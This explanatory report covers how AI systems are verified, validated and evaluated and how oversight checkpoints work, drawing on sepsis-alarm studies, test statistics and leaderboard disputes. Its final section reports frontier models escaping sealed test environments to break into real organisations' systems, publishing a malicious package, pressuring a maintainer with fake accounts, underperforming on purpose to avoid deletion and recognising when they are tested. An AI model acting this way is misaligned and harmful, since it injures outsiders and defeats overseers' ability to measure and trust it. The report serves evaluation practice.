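# Oversight checkpoints in the verification, validation and evaluation of AI systems: what to check and who should check it

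## What are verification, validation and evaluation, and what is an oversight checkpoint?

An organisation that builds or buys an AI system normally checks it before relying on it. Engineers have long divided this work into verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. AI developers also depend on evaluation, which measures what a system can do and how it tends to behave, whether or not a specification exists. An oversight checkpoint is a point at which work must not proceed until a named party has examined stated evidence and recorded a decision.

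The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, uses the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) to cover all the checking. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on TEVV, evaluation is the broadest of the four terms and covers any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of many evaluation methods. It uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure a characteristic, such as how many questions from a fixed dataset a system answers as expected. Interviewing users can be part of an evaluation but is not a test. People who work on AI models mostly use "evaluation" more narrowly, for measuring abilities and tendencies.

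### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. One of the most popular tools in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical software company Epic Systems first released in 2018.

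Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for that version. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations.

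Singh explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had defined sepsis as the cases hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

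This case shows the difference between verification and validation. The model could pass verification if Epic's definition were the specification. But a ward needs a warning before anyone has noticed the illness, and the model did badly at that. It raised an alert on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, but the differences between hospitals remained large. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the alarm threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare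 in Georgia. If a specification fixed the threshold at 37 everywhere, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

According to the same study, Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell under this exception, and at Emory about 10% did. A model that gives these patients no usable warning in that hour is behaving exactly as documented but doesn't help them.

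Hospitals also differ in whom they treat. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A vendor can verify a product once per version, but validation has to be repeated at each site that differs in a relevant way, which is why Wong and colleagues urge every hospital to do its own.

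Evaluation of the same model shows how much a result depends on the method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in two ways on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 when using each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, and 0.62 when counting every prediction separately. Both figures are correct, but the higher one measures how well the model identifies patients who develop sepsis over a whole stay, while the lower one reflects how much a nurse learns from the score at a given moment.

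### The other meaning of "validation"

Machine learning has its own, older use of the word "validation", and the two are easy to confuse. Developers usually split their data into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, compare candidate versions on another, called the "validation set", and keep the last for a final test. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation of radiological products, calls the validation set "tuning data", which is a clearer name, and distinguishes it from testing data, which the training algorithm never sees.

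The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed this clash in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the agency's acknowledgement that AI developers apply "validation" to data curation and model tuning. The FDA uses the word to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency advised companies not to use the word for training and tuning in their submissions. The FDA's diagram *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* lists "holdout validation" under model building and shows "verification and validation" as a separate, later phase.

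A good score on a validation set is weak evidence that a model will work well at a new hospital. The validation records usually come from the same collection as the training data. The developer also chose this version of the model because it scored well on those records, so the score overstates the model's performance.

### From design to use

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, treats test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as regular work at every stage of a system's life. Under its best practice, the people who verify and validate a model are separate from those who build it. Appendix A of the framework lists the TEVV tasks.

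At the design stage, the checkers examine whether the assumptions behind the system and its data fit the setting where people will use it. The first sepsis model went wrong at this stage because it used billing codes to stand in for the disease, and further testing against the same codes could not reveal the problem. During development, the team assesses the model itself. At deployment, the team tests the whole system in place, since an accurate sepsis score may still reach the wrong screen. It also recalibrates the system and checks that it complies with the law.

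The next stage is monitoring, updating and tracking errors. Checks are harder at this stage because the system can change what the checkers measure. Wong and colleagues point out that an alarm may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so the alarm could have seemed more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Patients and practices also change over the years, and NIST treats evaluation results in general as valid only for a limited time.

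### Why frontier models depend on evaluation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Unlike a sepsis model, which is built for one task, it may write software, summarise a contract and advise someone about a rash, so nobody can write a specification that covers all its uses. Its developer can still specify particular requirements, such as a maximum response time, and verify that the model meets them.

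Verification does not extend beyond such items. NIST states in its outline that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and that some requirements are hard to make precise enough to verify. Validation is difficult for a different reason, which is that it requires knowing how the system will be used. The developer understands the model but is unlikely to know what resellers and their customers do with it, while the customers know what they need but lack the developer's technical insight. A law firm can validate a research tool for its own lawyers, even one that runs on a frontier model, but the model's developer cannot do the same for every possible customer.

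In evaluation, the developer gives the model many tasks and measures what it does, including things that no customer asked for and no specification mentions, such as helping to attack a computer network. Evaluation provides less certainty because its results are tendencies and likelihoods, and the number of situations worth testing grows far faster than any budget. There is also no settled method. When NIST opened its draft guide on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), for comment in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

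### The state of NIST's draft standard

TEVV is one of two subjects NIST chose for its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025 to speed up the writing of AI standards. NIST writes a thorough first version with public input, then hands it to the bodies that make voluntary international standards, which may change it considerably. The TEVV draft has progressed slowly. NIST took comments on its outline until September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 the project page still had only that outline, although the companion draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, had reached its first full public version. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, also from July 2026, list a task group of outside organisations for the TEVV draft and give August as the expected restart of the consortium's work.

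The eventual text will set out concepts and processes. NIST does not plan to prescribe particular tests, because the methods are changing too fast.

NIST has moved faster on two related documents. In August 2026 it published a draft method for designing evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). An organisation that follows it starts from its own objectives, designs measurements to fit them, applies those measurements and interprets the results. NIST asked the public to comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, among other things, so the definitions are still open to revision. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2023 risk framework, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.

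### What makes a checkpoint

Verification, validation and evaluation produce evidence, but evidence alone does not stop a system from being used. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. They also report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model. Some of them may have tested it on their own patients and been satisfied. But the study's publication did not require anyone to review the result and decide whether to keep using the model.

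An oversight checkpoint creates that obligation. It has five parts, which a hospital about to switch on a sepsis alarm might fill in like this:

- The evidence required. The hospital asks for results on its own recent patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis, and it says so before anyone runs the test.
- The criterion. Suppose the alarm must catch 60% of cases while flagging no more than six patients for each one who has sepsis. On Wong and colleagues' figures three of the four health systems would pass, with four or five flagged patients per case. Michigan, with nearly eight, would not.
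- The party that decides. This is a named person or committee, for example the hospital's patient safety board. "The project team" is too vague, because nobody in particular then answers for the decision.
- The power to stop. If the alarm fails, it stays off until someone fixes the problem, even if the launch date has passed.
- The record. The board writes down what it saw, what it decided and why, so that somebody who was not in the room can judge the decision later.

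NIST's framework has similar parts. Under it, an organisation determines whether development or deployment "should proceed", documents how much risk it will tolerate, and brings in independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. If the risk is unacceptable, work should stop safely until the organisation can manage it. The criterion is the weakness, because NIST expressly does not prescribe a level of tolerable risk. An organisation can therefore set a lax limit and still have a checkpoint that looks complete on paper. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) describes a related failure from experience, in which organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

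A checkpoint differs from a test in that somebody has to act on the result. A hospital could test its alarm every week for a year without ever having to decide whether to keep it. In continuous monitoring, unlike at a checkpoint, the system keeps running while people watch it. Monitoring can lead to a checkpoint, for instance if alerts double after a software update and the hospital switches the alarm off until the board has met. An auditor usually looks back at whether an organisation followed its own rules or an outside standard, and reports the findings. The report may reveal that a team skipped a checkpoint, but by then the system is in use. An audit serves as a checkpoint only when work has to wait for the auditor's finding.

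Anyone who sets up a checkpoint for an AI system therefore has to decide what evidence to require and what result is good enough. They also have to decide who should do the checking, given that the people who know the system best usually work for the company that wants to release it.

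## What should be checked when a system is tested against its requirements and its intended use?

A hospital's patient safety board needs sound test results to make a good decision about a sepsis alarm. Some faults arise before testing, for instance when a requirement is so vague that no system could fail it, and others arise afterwards, when a team chooses which scores to pass on. The table lists the questions a reviewer should ask, in the order they come up. These questions apply to most AI systems, though tests of a frontier model's dangerous abilities need further checks.

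| Stage | Question | What the reviewer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Can a system fail this requirement? | A measurable requirement, and the reasoning that links it to the real need |
| Before | Did somebody fix the pass mark before seeing any results? | A dated document with the metric, the threshold and the definitions |
| Before | Are the test data separate from the training data? | The origin of each dataset, and who had access to it |
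| During | Does the metric measure what matters? | A count of each kind of error, and what each kind costs |
| During | Which groups and conditions does the test cover? | Separate results for each, with the number of cases |
| During | How large is the uncertainty? | Margins of error, and the number of independent trials |
| After | Did the team report every result? | A list of all the versions and runs |
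| After | What did the team leave untested? | A list of gaps, with a reason for accepting each one |

### Before the test

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car that must spot pedestrians at crossings to show how a safety need becomes a testable requirement. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The example starts from the requirement that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the system shall identify pedestrians on or near it "in their correct position". Nobody can test this until someone decides how much error in position is acceptable. The detailed version requires the model to locate the relevant feature to within 5 pixels in each video frame,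 and to detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The model must do both across a defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

A requirement can be measurable and still be wrong. Under AMLAS, experts in the field review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets all of them and observe the results. If a simulated car meets every requirement and still hits someone, the requirements are at fault. A similar review by ward doctors might have caught the billing-code problem in Epic's first sepsis model.

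The pass mark can come from an existing system's performance, a published standard, or the judgement of experts and users. Somebody needs to write it down, along with the definitions behind it, before the results arrive. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the definition used. The second version of Epic's sepsis model scored patients every 15 minutes at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, but clinicians never saw the scores. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. If a hospital had required an AUC of at least 0.90 without naming a definition, the model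 would have passed under the first definition and failed under the other two.

The next check is whether the test data are new to the system. Besides the usual training, tuning and test data, AMLAS requires a separate set of verification data, which is used only once the developers consider the model fit for release. Unlike the developers, the people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. For example, a good verification set might well include an icy road in fog and rain with a vehicle approaching on the wrong side, a scene that a normal collection of road images will rarely include.

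Hawkins and colleagues insist that developers must not see the test data. A developer who knows which image the model got wrong can train the model to handle that image, and the model may still fail on every similar image. Information from the test data can also reach the model by accident if one patient's records end up in both the training and test sets. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by training on encounters from early 2023 and testing on encounters from 2024, with no overlap between the two populations.

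Keeping test material separate from training data is harder for language models, because their training text may include the published test. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system trained on a benchmark's contents, or even just its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material. One remedy is to keep the questions or the answers private. NIST is doing this in a new programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

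### During the test

Accuracy is close to useless as a metric for testing a sepsis alarm. In a 2021 Michigan study, only 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alarm that never went off would have been right about 93% of the time. The study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used several other metrics to assess the model retrospectively on 27,697 adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, with a narrow margin of error (0.62 to 0.64), so chance cannot explain the poor result.

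The researchers also counted what followed when the alarm went off at a score of 6 or higher, because the AUC doesn't show what will happen on a ward once the alarm is on. The alarm flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. The researchers then compared it with what clinicians were already doing. Among the patients with sepsis whom it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Those are the patients an alarm is meant to help, and staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

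These figures describe only the first version. Wong and colleagues ran both versions at the same time at their four health systems, with the old one running silently. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version performed better at every site and every threshold. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. In 2026, researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and calculated an AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. That seems fair for the new version, but it doesn't help the hospitals that still use the old one.

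The choice of metric matters for the new version too. Staff would review 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours, but four to eight for each case counted over the whole stay.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less serious than misreading it as 70 mph, but each adds one to a plain count of errors. The reviewer should therefore ask for the errors broken down by kind.

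For language models, the harder problem is often construct validity, or how well a test measures what evaluators say it measures. A bank that tests a customer service model with a multiple-choice quiz on banking rules will learn something about the model's knowledge but little about whether customers can follow its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability precisely in advance and to measure its components separately. It also points out that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. When another model does the grading, evaluators should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

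A system can perform well on average but poorly for the people most relevant to its intended use. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC of 0.89 covered everyone who came to the hospitals, and 68% of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were presumably easy to distinguish from the very sick. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the alarm on its wards should look at the AUC for these admitted patients.

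The gap may also be in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for both sexes. A test set drawn from the same records would have contained too few women to show a problem.

Results for small groups need particular care, because a margin of error can be narrow even when the group contains almost no cases. Dutta and colleagues had 1,397 obstetric admissions, and under each of two definitions exactly one of them counted as sepsis. The AUC for this group was 0.04 under one definition and 0.80 under the other, both with very narrow intervals. The intervals were narrow because the researchers calculated them by resampling the patients many times. Resampling changes which patients without sepsis are in the comparison, but with a single case it can't show how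 the model would do on a different woman with sepsis, so the model's performance in this group is unknown. The reviewer needs the number of cases next to every subgroup result.

### What a run without failures proves

Three hundred trials without a failure are not enough to show that a system never fails, or even that it hardly ever does.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

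The general rule follows from setting the chance of a clean run to 5% and solving for *p*:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. With 300 trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If people use the system 10,000 times a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day, so the team may need much stronger evidence. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 uses, the team would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

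If the system fails once in the 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the team then repairs the fault, the repaired system needs 300 new trials before the rule applies again. Passing the same 300 trials is not enough, because the team made the repair with knowledge of the test.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The 300 trials might be photographs of 30 pedestrians, ten of each. If the system recognises each person in either all ten photographs or none, the team effectively has 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. Three hundred rewordings of the same few customer questions have the same weakness. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, since 300 successes in daylight leave the failure rate at night unknown.

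Scores are also uncertain. If a model can answer 80% of a certain kind of question, its scores on samples of 400 will vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the usual 95% margin is about 4 points either way. If two models score 80 and 82 on separate samples of that size, the results don't show which is better. NIST's AI 800-3 report goes beyond this calculation by fitting statistical models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. This lets evaluators estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

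### Choosing the best score

The same 2 points of luck become a bigger problem when a team chooses among several versions of a system. Suppose it has ten versions, each with a true score of 80. It tests each one on a separate sample of 400 questions and reports only the highest score.

If a team tests ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 80, and reports only the highest result, that result will probably be too high. When the measured scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the true score. The team will typically report about 83, even though every test was fair and nobody altered a number. If the pass mark is 83, each variant has about a 7% chance of reaching it by luck, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 50%.

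In practice the inflation is often smaller, because teams usually give every variant the same questions, so some of the luck is common to all of them. Some variants may also really be better, in which case choosing the top scorer brings a real gain too. Teams can separate this gain from luck by testing the winner again on new questions, where the part of its lead that came from luck will tend to disappear.

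A dispute about the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows how this works in practice. Visitors to the site type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and could publish the score of just one. For January to March 2025, in the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

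It is less clear how much a company could gain from this. The paper's simulation gives about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both be right. Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, which is easier to interpret. They entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. When they entered two versions that differed, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

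Arena rejected much of this. It argued that the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. By its own analysis, choosing among variants adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also denied favouring any provider, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to all of them.

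Arena is right that the two copies differed only by chance, but a company exploits chance differences when it publishes the best of many scores. The margins of error in the experiment were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 10 points, and the best score among 27 equally good variants would on average be about 20 points too high. That is well below 100 points, but still enough to move a model past several competitors until new votes correct its score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and it is no reason to doubt the counts, but it is another reason to prefer the experiment to the simulation.

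Private testing can also weaken the separation between training and test data, because each variant collects prompts from visitors and its developer can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so the result does not prove an equal gain on the leaderboard. It does show that a developer with these data can do much better on similar questions.

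Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a few private variants at a time, for example three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still allows providers to test several variants and receive the results privately. A score from private testing now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A provider that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must also confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on Arena. The new votes correct most of the inflation in the published score. However, readers still don't learn how many variants a company tried or how the others scored, and anyone running a checkpoint should insist on having this information.

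### What a verification record contains

Even a team that reports everything will have left something untested. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. If the team distinguishes seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of visual obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Testing one image of each would be a lot of work and would prove very little. Under the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% for every combination would require about 5 million images.

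No team will collect all of these combinations, so the record has to include which ones are missing and why the system is acceptable without them. Some gaps are unavoidable. For example, nobody can ethically film small children running in front of fast cars. Others are easy to overlook because they concern the purpose of the whole system. Wong and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure whether the sepsis alarm reduces deaths, so a hospital that buys it for that purpose needs other evidence.

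Under AMLAS, the team documents its verification in two places, a set of results and a log of how it obtained them. For the road sign system, they would include:

- **A result for every requirement.** The team must carry out at least one verification activity for each safety requirement and report the outcome in terms that mean something to a safety engineer. A mathematical proof that the system tolerates tiny changes in pixel values is of little use until someone works out what it implies for driving in rain.
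- **Coverage.** The results show which lighting, weather and other conditions the tests included, alone and in combination.
- **The tests and the reasons for them.** The log lists each test with its settings and limits, and explains why the team chose it. If the team used formal proofs, the log explains how it translated the requirements from ordinary language into mathematics.
- **Protection of the data.** The log describes how the team kept the verification data away from the developers.
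- **Separation of the people.** The log gives evidence that verification was independent of development, to a degree that depends on how critical the system is.

The team keeps logs of how it gathered the data, built the model and chose between candidate versions. A reviewer can use these logs to check whether the team obtained any scores besides the one it reported.

AMLAS dates from 2021 and mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples, such as images of road signs. For language models, the record should also cover changes to the test itself, because evaluators often adjust the wording of prompts or the marking scheme between runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader can then see, for instance, that a model passed on the sixth wording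 of a prompt after failing on the first five.

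## What should be checked when a frontier model is evaluated for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour?

A developer testing whether its model could help someone attack a hospital's computers hopes for a low score, unlike the vendor of a sepsis alarm, because a low score means fewer restrictions on the release. A broken tool, a refused request or anything else that lowers the score therefore makes the model look safer than it is. When developers test for misbehaviour, the risk is that the model behaves well in the test and badly elsewhere.

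### Whether a low score means inability

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do. If they make little effort, the model may score low even if it can do more.

Refusals are an obvious cause of low scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its tests of hacking ability without the filters it adds for the public. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company wants to measure what the underlying model can do. For some tests, Anthropic also uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training.

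Outside testers often don't have that option. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside evaluation of Claude Fable 5, whose filters flagged some of the testers' requests. Most testers used the programming interface, where a flagged request produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Neither choice shows what Fable 5 could have done with the request.

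Evaluators should also allow for repeated attempts, since an attacker can often make 50. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, it will usually fail a test that allows only one attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Poor tools can also hide a model's ability. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams had serious practical problems, some caused by the software around the model. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. The teams might have scored higher with better software, so the low scores are not firm evidence of a limit on the model's ability.

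A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, but it had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). However, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

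A reviewer can check elicitation by reading the failed runs and sorting them by cause. Plotting the score against elicitation effort also helps. If the score was still rising when the evaluators ran out of time or money, they haven't found the model's limit.

### The test environment

In 2026 some tests of dangerous abilities harmed outsiders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. It disclosed a fourth in September.

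All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents in its September assessment:

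- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into another organisation's system and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag at the fictional company it was supposed to attack. In four separate runs it attacked a real company with almost the same name. It copied user data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account.
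- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the system was real. When Anthropic re-ran that part of the session, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

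The open connection was the immediate cause, but a check of the set-up would have needed to cover more than the network. The table draws on the two accounts above and on the rules Anthropic now applies to itself and its partners, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Comparing names and testing the stop command are further checks that follow from the incidents.

| Fault | Why it mattered | What a check has to cover |
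|---|---|---|
| The machines could reach the internet | Every incident depended on it | Test every route out before each evaluation |
| The prompt set no limits on where to look | The models treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise | State the permitted targets and actions as instructions, e.g. "You should not access the internet" |
| A fictional company resembled a real one | Opus 4.7 attacked the real one | Compare the names and addresses in the exercise with real ones |
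| The intended target was out of reach | Models looked for other targets | Confirm that a solution exists and that the target is online |
| The command to give up failed | Opus 4.6 could not end its run | Try the stop command first |
| Nobody was watching live | Runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours | Run a monitor that knows the limits, ends the run and alerts a person |

Anthropic also asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sealed environment beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet access.

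Sealing the network is not always possible. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That is a sensible standard, since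 evaluators run these tests because they don't yet know what the model will do.

Faults in the test environment also distort the results. Even an able model will fail an exercise that has no solution, and a reviewer who sees only the total score will mistake that failure for inability. AISI once accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert.

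A statement that no incidents occurred is only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which was discovered while the company was gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of this. In June its system card described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. After the incidents, the company built a simulated exercise that resembled them, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 39% for Opus 4.8. The comparison is a little biased against Mythos 5, because the scenario copies situations in which that model had already done badly and the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.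 Still, the earlier audits had missed a large difference. Anthropic says it had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Evaluators can add that scenario, as Anthropic has done. They have more trouble with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result doesn't show how it will behave in use.

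Published figures on how often models recognise tests are high, although they measure different things. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. According to IAPS, the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading its answers would have revealed little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a figure of 96% for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in a test of whether the model reliably acts as intended (alignment).

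Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. Investigators examine the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

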